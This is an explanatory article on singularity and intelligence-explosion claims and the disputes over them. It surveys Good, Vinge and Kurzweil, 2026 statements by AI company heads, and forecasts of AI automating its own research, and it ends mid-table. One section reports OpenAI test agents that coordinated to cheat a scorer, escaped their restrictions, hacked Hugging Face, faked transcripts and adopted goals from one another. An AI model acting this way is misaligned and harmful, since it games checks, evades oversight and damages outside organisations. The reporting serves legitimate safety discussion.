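# Claims of a near-term AI singularity or a simulated world: why they are disputed and how they differ from forecasts

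## What "singularity", "intelligence explosion" and "simulation" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI-driven change becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict. The idea dates from the 1950s, and for decades it interested mainly mathematicians, science-fiction writers and a few futurists. By 2026 some heads of AI companies were using the word to describe the present, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. Talk of the singularity often comes with two other claims, that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway loop and that we live in a computer simulation. Speakers do not always mean the same thing by these terms.

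### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" for human history is attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann. His friend Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation between them about how technology and ways of life kept changing faster. This seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not go on. Ulam's one-sentence account gives no date or mechanism and doesn't mention intelligent machines. The term comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving a sensible answer, as 1/x does when x is zero.

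Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) develops this into an argument, the core of which is reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the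 last invention that man need ever make". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

The premises do not justify the word "unquestionably". They show that the machine could make a better machine, but not that the next improvement will come as quickly or be as large, since each one may be harder to find than the last. Much of the modern dispute is about whether improvements would slow down or shrink in this way.

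Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, combined Good's loop with von Neumann's term "singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Greater-than-human intelligence would cause it, and Vinge saw four ways to create that intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He argued by comparison with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out a "what if" in their heads. Machines that ran such trials far faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and animals. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence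 the essence of the singularity, though he thought von Neumann had meant only ordinary progress.

Vinge also gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. If it was not going to happen, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. There would then be very powerful machines, but nothing would ever wake up. Many later claims give no date and don't say what would show them to be wrong.

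In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Kurzweil (2005) put dates on the idea. In a Q&A about the book, Kurzweil expected the hardware and software for human-level AI to exist by the end of the 2020s. Tiny robots in the blood and brain would then join people to machines, and the nonbiological part of human intelligence would predominate in the 2030s. Kurzweil set the singularity itself at 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Around then, progress would be too fast for "unenhanced" human intelligence to follow, but Kurzweil expected people who had merged with machines to keep up, whereas Vinge expected the human era to end. Kurzweil has stood by the early date, and in a Science Friday interview about the book's sequel recalled a 1999 prediction that AI would be able to do anything a human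 can do by 2029.

### Three senses of one word

"Singularity" had come to mean so many things that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted its users into schools of thought. His division still works, with a small adjustment for current usage.

Vinge's singularity is a *limit to prediction*. Nobody can work out what minds much smarter than ours would do, just as you can't know where a far better chess player will move unless you play at that player's level. Good's is a *runaway in machine intelligence*, in which each improvement to the machine would set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows when each fission sets off more than one other. Other people use the word for a *period of large but gradual change*, with no particular day on which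 the singularity happens. The nearest of Yudkowsky's schools is "accelerating change", the view that new technology speeds up the development of more technology. The strong form of this view is that progress follows curves smooth enough to forecast from.

The mild versions of these ideas support each other, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong versions tend to contradict each other. If someone extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and the forecast is accurate, then that AI did not make the future unpredictable. But if smarter machines take over the research and work at the speed of transistors, progress will no longer follow the trend. An accurate long-range technology forecast is therefore evidence for one kind of singularity and against another.

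In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had been unable to solve, and Musk cited such results as a sign that the singularity had arrived. The results clearly count as part of a period of large but gradual change. They do not amount to a runaway, because a new theorem does not by itself produce a better AI. For that, the same abilities would have to speed up AI research, and keep speeding it up. It is least clear whether the results show a limit to prediction. A mathematician may no longer be able to guess which famous problems will still be open next year, but Vinge meant that people would become unable to predict the future in general, and most of life in 2026 remained about as predictable as before. The neuroscientist Anil Seth applied a similarly broad standard, telling Live Science that the singularity has "got to be good at everything and change everything".

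AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to the risks of AI, notes that people have used "singularity" inconsistently. It says researchers in AI alignment (the work of making AI do what people intend) now seldom use the word and prefer narrower terms.

### Self-improvement, AGI and superintelligence

*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement strong enough that each round of progress comes faster than the last. Suppose an AI company takes twelve months to double the ability of its systems, and then hands the research to those systems. If the next doublings take six months, three months and six weeks, that is an intelligence explosion. If they take twelve months each, or slow from twelve months to eighteen and then twenty-seven, the AI is still improving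 itself, but there is no intelligence explosion.

What the loop includes also matters. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that what counts as the "self" depends on where one draws the boundary around the system. If AI writes a company's code but people choose the experiments and judge the results, only part of the loop is automated. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software from one that also needs better chip designs, and from one that needs more chip factories as well. Software is likely to be automated first and has the shortest delays, while factories take the longest.

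The move to superintelligence is called a *takeoff*, which is hard if it is quick and abrupt and soft if it is gradual. A soft takeoff does not rule out an intelligence explosion. According to AISafety.info, the safety researcher Paul Christiano expects a slow takeoff but still thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely, because growth can be smooth and end up extremely fast.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across nearly all mental work, but definitions vary widely. Kurzweil describes it as a computer that can do anything a human can do. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, on which AI would have to equal the best human experts. Someone could reasonably expect AGI years earlier under a looser definition, so a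 predicted date means little without the definition behind it.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field of thought. Brundage (2015) described it in much the same way in a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject. Vinge had already distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which would think as a person does but much faster, from a "strongly superhuman" one, which would think better. Speed alone might never produce the second kind, since a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand dog-years might still have no human insight.

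### Linear, exponential and faster than exponential

People often describe growth in AI as "exponential" when it isn't. A quantity that grows linearly gains the same amount in each period, while one that grows exponentially gains the same percentage and so always takes the same time to double. Growth is faster than exponential when the percentage rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. In the table, all three kinds of growth start at 100 and reach 200 after twelve months.

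| Month | Linear (adds 100 a year) | Exponential (doubles every 12 months) | Faster than exponential (each doubling takes half as long as the last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 150 | 141 | 133 |
| 12 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 18 | 250 | 283 | 400 |
| 21 | 275 | 336 | 800 |
| 22.5 | 288 | 367 | 1,600 |
| 24 | 300 | 400 | no finite value |

The last column follows the formula 2,400 / (24 − *t*), where *t* is the month. This is a hyperbola, like 1/x, and it has a singularity in the strict sense at month 24, whereas the exponential column never has one. The columns differ little in the first year, when the curve that eventually grows fastest is the lowest, so a short record of noisy data is a poor guide to which kind of growth is under way.

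This is a problem for predictions that take a date from an exponential curve, because such a curve has no special point. In Kurzweil's main trend, computing power per dollar and similar measures double about every year, which multiplies them by a thousand in ten years and a billion in thirty. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that a billionfold advantage gives no reason to choose 2045, and that the changes Kurzweil predicted for the early 2030s would already be disruptive enough. Seth makes a related point about people who feel that they are living at the turning point, which is that an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from anywhere on it.

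Faster-than-exponential growth does occur, and the best-known example is world population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the world's population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a milk bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow at a higher percentage rate instead of a lower one. They fitted a hyperbola to the estimates with a typical error of about 7%. The curve reached infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years, and with some humour they gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026, which has just passed.

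Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* used data up to 2023 and found that population did enter a hyperbolic phase around 1700, one that pointed to a singularity in 2030. But growth fell below the curve soon after the 1960 paper was published. The original formula gives about 27 billion people for 2020, when the actual figure was just under eight billion. Parents had begun to have fewer children than they could afford to raise, so extra wealth no longer led to extra people, which ended the feedback that had driven the acceleration. Because no physical quantity can reach infinity, a formula must break down by the date at which its curve does, and the useful question is how far growth gets before then. For AI, the doubt is whether a similar feedback would last, with better AI continuing to produce still better AI at a rising rate.

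People commonly use two measures to see which curve AI is on. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on work that takes a professional four hours, however long the model itself takes. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a single score for a model's ability, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Combining benchmarks allows comparisons over a longer period than any one test does, because a test stops being informative once the best models answer nearly everything correctly.

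### The simulation hypothesis

The *simulation hypothesis* is the claim that our surroundings and our own minds are produced by a computer program that someone else is running. It is stronger than Bostrom's *simulation argument*, in which he argues only that at least one of three propositions is true, one of them being that we are probably simulated. Kurzweil's prediction that people will one day spend their time in convincing virtual worlds, which he compared to *The Matrix*, is also different, because people who entered such a world would have had a life outside it.

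The simulation hypothesis has little logical connection to the singularity. People often discuss them together because both involve computers vastly more powerful than today's, which would either outthink humanity or simulate it, and because the same writers are often drawn to both. Kurzweil, for example, included "Our Simulation Is Turned Off" in a list of existential risks. People also tend to state both claims without a date or a test. A singularity claim can include them, as Vinge showed by giving a range of years and describing what failure would look like. This is harder for the simulation hypothesis because it concerns what the world already is, so there is no date to predict, and a good enough simulation might look the same from the inside as a world that nobody is running.

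## Public statements that the singularity has arrived, and the replies

Since mid-2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have each said that the singularity has begun or is close. None of them has defined "singularity" precisely enough for anyone to check the claim, so their other statements from the time are the best guide to what they mean.

### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis said

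In June 2025 Altman wrote in a blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", that takeoff had started and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He added that so far it was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He expected AI systems that could work out novel insights to arrive in 2026, and thought that robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. The first prediction came true when AI began to solve open problems in mathematics. Fortune (2025) noted that Altman was not yet talking about fully automated self-improvement, and that the title seemed to place him among those who expect a slow takeoff. Of the three senses of "singularity", the post best fits large but gradual change.

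In January 2026, as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, Musk made a stronger claim, saying on a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity". LaPresse (2026) quotes him calling it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", the boundary of a black hole. This comes close to Vinge's limit to prediction, since nobody outside can see past an event horizon, but a change can be irreversible and still predictable. Musk's evidence was that better algorithms, chips and data were making AI grow exponentially, and exponential growth has no point of no return. He also called 2026 "the year of the Singularity", according to Electrek (2026), having earlier predicted AGI by 2025.

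Later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Musk said that there might be AI "smarter than any human" by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027, according to the Forum's transcript. He said that by 2030 or 2031 AI would probably be smarter than all of humanity together. This is the easiest of his statements to treat as a forecast, but he named no test that would settle it. AI already beats everyone at some tasks and does worse than ordinary workers at others, so the answer depends on which tasks count. Musk also said he didn't know what would happen in ten years, which is consistent with Vinge's sense of the singularity, but in the same conversation he predicted that robots would outnumber people.

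On 31 January Musk commented on Moltbook, a new social network where AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) post messages to each other. Some agents swapped technical tips, one complained about its owner, and another called for private spaces that humans could not read. Musk called this "just the very early stages of the singularity" and added that humanity was using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. Energy use is one way to measure how far a civilisation has developed, but none of the three senses of "singularity" depends on it. Moltbook was also poor evidence. Ma (2026) noted in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* that people may have written some of the most sensational posts themselves, or prompted their bots to write them. Andrej Karpathy, the OpenAI co-founder whose post Musk was answering, thought a network of this size was unprecedented.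 He was unsure whether it was the start of a coordinated machine takeover, but certain it was a computer security nightmare.

Hassabis has been more cautious, claiming little about the present but a great deal about the next ten years. He closed Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 by saying that humanity was "at the foothills of the singularity", and told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that he and his colleagues had debated whether to end that way. In an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said AGI could arrive in four years or even sooner. At an event that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) described in June, he said he expected people to realise in ten years that they had been standing in the foothills, and that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times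 faster. That would fit about a century of change into about a decade, which is very fast but still counts as large, gradual change.

Altman returned to the subject on the podcast *Relentless* on 25 July 2026. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said, describing it as the moment he and his colleagues used to discuss over lunch without being serious. Journalists disagreed about what he meant. ABC7 News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* took him to mean that AI could now improve itself, which suggests a runaway process. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, connected the remark with the 2025 blog post and with a transformation that begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. The second reading better fits Altman's earlier writing and the state of the technology. In early August, people still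 chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computers, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" at about the same time, in reply to a post about recent advances in AI, and repeated it a few days later, adding that AI was "already superhuman at many things". *Elon Musk* (Mark, 2026) records that on 22 November he wrote that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". That day he also welcomed people to the singularity because of a claimed safety improvement in Tesla's self-driving software, according to a news item reposted on an internet forum in *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026). By then he was using "singularity" for both the arrival of superintelligence and an update to a car's software. His July comment that AI was superhuman at many things was true, but the November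 claim of superintelligence is much stronger, and he gave no evidence for it in the post.

### The Hugging Face incident

The advances that prompted Musk's first July post included an attack by OpenAI's agents. That month OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack with reduced safeguards. It intended most of the agents to work alone and without internet access. Agents trying to cheat on the test got around both restrictions, set up a shared message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called the incident "possibly the first of its kind" in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach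 caused by one of its models* (2026).

People understandably connected this with the singularity, because popular definitions often include a loss of human control and OpenAI's agents had done something dangerous that nobody at the company had asked for. Vinge had also written in 1993 that the event that set off the singularity would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", and Live Science quoted this line in its coverage. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had left a test environment too, and had hacked several outside organisations.

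Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), their report, was published in August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' step-by-step reasoning. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

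The attack began when one agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and posted a message. Within a few hours, more than 50 others were posting, and they soon found a way to get the answer to any task on the test. They carried on because they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers they had clearly got by cheating. The most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. Agents also tried to make their transcripts look innocent, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked output, though all the fakes the investigators saw were easy-to-notice tests. The investigators found that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In one of the worst cases, an agent gave a malicious code change a misleading description.

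The agents had also misunderstood the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's scorer did not check how an agent had found the answer, so the extra work did not improve scores. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an earlier OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that appeared impossible.

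Nearly all of the investigators' data came from a single week, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover its safeguards or the full extent of the break-in. OpenAI has since said that agents were using such message boards during training from May. The evidence is still enough to show a partial loss of control, because hundreds of agents worked together towards something that their developers did not want. The agents were not doing AI research or producing a better model, so the incident is not evidence of runaway self-improvement. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called it a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. Her judgement is about danger and could be right whether or not the singularity has arrived.

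### Whether any definition fits

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus went through the definitions one at a time. He observed that people had not merged with machines, as Kurzweil's definition requires, and that they could still see some way into the future and switch AI off. He also observed that no machine far surpassed all human intellectual activity, as Good's requires. By his count, AI could do at most two of the ten tasks that he and Brundage had drawn up. He added that companies that had cut staff because of AI were quietly hiring people again.

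This refutes Musk's claim that superintelligence has arrived, unless AI has since mastered most of the list. It is weaker evidence against Altman's and Hassabis's claims, because the definitions Marcus used describe a completed singularity, while Altman said that one had begun and Hassabis that one was near. Marcus himself calls "foothills" the safer word. The number of tasks AI has mastered can also change quickly. At about that time, OpenAI was telling officials in Washington that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science, which is relevant to the task of making Nobel-calibre discoveries, though not to the one about screenplays. The rehiring is evidence against the age of abundance that Musk promises, but it is little evidence against runaway AI progress, which would start inside AI companies. Axios noted that even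 a rapid intelligence explosion there could take far longer to change daily life.

Altman can answer Marcus's objection only by weakening his claim. If "in the singularity" means only a period of large but gradual change, the statement is probably true, but someone could have said much the same about the spread of the internet. This weaker claim is also hard to test because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez remarked, people could take each new ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

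Anil Seth is right that the feeling of being at a turning point is not evidence of one if growth is exponential. But his objection would fail if measurements showed growth to be faster than exponential, because some moments would then be special. His objection also gives no reason to dismiss an event such as the attack on Hugging Face, which people can examine directly.

Seth also told Live Science that AI is very good at coding and mathematical proofs but much weaker at common sense and at acting in the physical world. This is strong evidence against the idea that superintelligence is already here, but weaker evidence against runaway AI progress in the future. AI research consists largely of coding and mathematics, so a system could speed it up even if it could not do physical tasks such as housework.

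Seth thinks people will be able to identify a singularity, if there is one, only in hindsight, and Hassabis said nearly the same at Stanford. This makes Musk's confidence hard to justify, but it should not reassure anyone worried about the risks. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* that because it is hard to know when AI has crossed the threshold, countries have little time to agree on how to prevent a race to superintelligence.

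### Poor security, borrowed goals and the off switch

Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at the University of Cambridge, explained the Hugging Face incident more simply, saying that neither company was competent at security. Engineers routinely run risky software in a sealed environment, or sandbox, and Crowcroft had helped design a system that lets people work safely on confidential data from Britain's National Health Service. He believed that agents that got out had never been in a proper sandbox.

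OpenAI's own account supports much of this. According to its technical report, the safeguards were weaker than those on its public products, and the public safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. An internal team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was.

Crowcroft went too far, though, in dismissing the attack as "script kiddie automation", meaning an amateur running other people's hacking tools. OpenAI says that the agents found and combined several new security flaws. They also obtained limited private data and credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging, whereas Crowcroft thought that they had reached nothing confidential. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them, each with its own task, organised an attack on another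 company. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Crowcroft is still right about the main point, that the attack is not evidence of superintelligence, because a good team of human hackers could probably have done the same.

Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, accepted that escaping a sandbox would be part of a singularity. But he told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, and "that didn't happen at all". People had assigned the task, and OpenAI was able to shut the agents down.

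"At all" is too strong. OpenAI says one cause of the incident was that agents adopted goals from one another. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might help the group. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. No person had given the agents these goals, although the goals all grew out of a test that people had set.

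OpenAI was able to shut the agents down, but it acted late. Repairs in early July happened to wipe the agents' message board, and they had rebuilt it by 8 July. When OpenAI began to stop the test runs on 19 July, agents already had administrator access to one of its research clusters. The company then locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some training. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the company had slowed its most advanced development by late August. This supports Marcus's point that people can still stop when they choose to, as long as they notice in time.

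Jackson's conditions are about control, and none of the three senses of "singularity" requires them. An AI with no goals of its own could set off an intelligence explosion if people told it to do AI research and it did the work well enough. An AI might also be dangerous without ever improving itself if it had its own goals.

Other sceptics focused on self-improvement. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), academics replied to Altman that AI cannot yet learn as it goes along or make itself smarter. Bostrom was less dismissive in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but compared today's AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The agents in the Hugging Face incident partly got around this limit by leaving notes, so that one could build on what another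 had found. The notes made the group more capable but did not improve the underlying model. However, self-improvement may not require a model that learns on the job, because a company can use one model's work to train the next.

Crowcroft agrees that AI is slowly taking over most of the work of improving AI. He doesn't find this remarkable, because people have used tools to make better tools since they began shaping flint, and programmers have long used compilers (programs that turn code into a form a computer can run) to build better software. But people decided what to build with those tools, so the comparison would no longer hold if AI also decided which ideas to try and which results to trust.

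## The case that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway loop

People who expect an intelligence explosion think AI will soon take over all AI research. They expect it to write the code first, then run the experiments, and finally make the decisions people still make about which research to do. Because a company can run many copies of such a system at once, and each improvement also makes the system a better researcher, they expect progress to outpace any trend set by human researchers. By late 2026, AI was writing the code for AI research and running clearly defined experiments. It had begun to choose which research to do, but the runaway loop was still a prediction.

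In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) separates the claim that AI will improve itself in a loop from two others that often come with it: that the loop will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Each claim needs its own evidence, because AI could take over AI research without becoming better than people at everything else.

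### From writing code to choosing experiments

*Import AI 455*, a May 2026 issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, collects public evidence for the early steps. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026. Time horizons grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours. Much of an AI researcher's work is tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching an experiment, so it is now within reach of AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro published in June, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase.

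AI has also become good at running experiments. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In another test, Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns against expecting similar gains in real training, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the original program leaves.

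PostTrainBench comes closer to testing the self-improvement loop, because it has AI agents train other AI models. The agents take small models that have had only basic training and try to raise their scores on standard tests. In April 2026 the best agents reached 25% to 28%, while versions trained by human experts scored 51%. Clark considers the agents' scores "already quite meaningful", though they were still well below the human experts' result.

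In all these tests, people set the goal and decided how to score it. Anthropic has two pieces of evidence on whether AI can choose the research for itself. In the first, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers the agents could close. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not work cleanly on full-sized models.

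The second piece of evidence concerns research judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. It preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models could therefore catch some of a researcher's mistakes but did not yet have better judgement overall.

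### Whether AI needs original ideas to improve itself

Clark agrees that AI cannot yet come up with radically new ideas, but doubts that it needs them. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. Most of this is routine engineering, which AI does well. So an AI without much originality could still improve itself, though more slowly than one with new ideas.

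Clark concludes from this that there is at least a 60% chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He puts the chance at 30% for 2027 and does not expect it in 2026. He chooses 2028 over an earlier date because he thinks progress needs some creativity, which AI has not yet shown in a major way. If it has not happened by the end of 2028, he will take that as a sign of a fundamental flaw in current methods that people will have to fix.

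Unlike Musk's statements, Clark's forecast has a date, a probability and an account of what failure would mean, but the event it predicts is less clear. Clark describes a system that "could plausibly" build its own successor at the start of the essay, and a leading model that is able to train one near the end. The second description is closer to being testable, while people could argue for years about the first. The forecast could also come true without an intelligence explosion, because a model that trained its successor unaided might take longer than a human team or produce only a slightly better model.

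The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to a similar view later in the year. For about a year and a half he had argued that AI could not replace most workers because it did not learn on the job, and early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match or beat the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI that AI is already speeding up their research, but a major reason he changed his mind was AI's progress in mathematics. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and in the autumn of 2026 an AI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that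 each carry a million-dollar prize.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept can matter more to them than a long list of proofs. AI companies mainly want whatever makes training cheaper or models smarter, and do not need to know why it works. AI is good at searching for such improvements because it is very persistent and can combine ideas from many fields. Patel gives the example of the transformer, which a friend who works in AI thinks people could have invented two years earlier, since some of the ideas behind it were already known.

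AI can search this way only if it can tell when it has succeeded. One critic, Cindy Wu, told Patel that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague aims into measures that a system can pursue without cheating. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures already exist. Companies can check how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves.

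This is a good answer for the first stage of training, where developers are trying to make the model better at predicting unseen text. The comparison with mathematics is weaker because a computer can check a finished proof with little computation, but testing whether an idea improves a large model requires training one, since an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Anthropic's safety experiment ran into this problem.

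### Three futures, and the one Anthropic expects

Favaro and Clark describe three possible outcomes. In one, the trend stalls because larger models and more data don't produce research judgement, or because the world runs short of chips and electricity. They don't think this is likely, because every ability they can measure has kept improving along the same curve.

In another future, AI does most of the development work while people still set the direction and judge the results. Favaro and Clark think the evidence points to this future. They expect such large productivity gains that a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. But the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the whole, a rule called Amdahl's law. If people keep doing a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole process can run at most ten times faster, however good the AI becomes. Anthropic has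 already found that its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

In the remaining scenario, AI builds its own successors, and the pace depends on computing power and on how quickly AI finds more efficient methods. This scenario is the most likely to produce a runaway. Favaro and Clark call it plausible but not inevitable. They think such AI might make clinical trials more productive, but it would still have to wait to learn what a drug does over decades of use, and it could not hold elections earlier than a constitution allows.

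*When AI builds itself* does not present AI research without people as the most likely of its three futures, although Clark had put the chance of it at 60% or more a month earlier. The two views are compatible if people direct the work for a couple more years and then stop. The paper gives no dates or probabilities for the three futures, so it is harder to check than Clark's essay.

### How automated coding could lead to superintelligence

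The prediction that AI progress will speed up sharply depends on running many copies of an AI model as researchers. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but the company can then run many copies of it at once. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, imagines a company using such copies to go from a few hundred researchers to more than 100,000 times as many, all working day and night. At the time, better algorithms were making AI about three times more efficient each year. With that many researchers, the gain might be 100,000-fold in a year, equal to ten years of progress at the old rate.

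A year later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster. *AI 2027* measures the loop with a "progress multiplier", the number of weeks that researchers without AI would need to match one week of OpenBrain's progress in algorithms. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments, but leaves out gains from buying more chips, which make up about half of AI progress.

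In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, meaning that progress is 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. It reaches three in January 2027 with Agent-2, which is almost as good as the best experts at carrying out experiments but only as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at choosing them. By March the company has 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a coder that works 30 times faster than a person, but the multiplier is only four because there are not enough chips for all the experiments. Agent-3 then automates most of the research, and the multiplier reaches ten. Agent-4, the next system, is better than any human researcher, and the company has superintelligence by the end of 2027.

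In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain where these speeds come from. They start by assuming that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. For each later milestone, they estimate how long human researchers would need to reach it with no help from AI and no extra computing power for training, and then how much AI would shorten that time.

| Milestone | Time people would need to reach the next one | Progress multiplier | Median date (80% range) |
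|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 15% chance of no time, otherwise about 4 years | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) |
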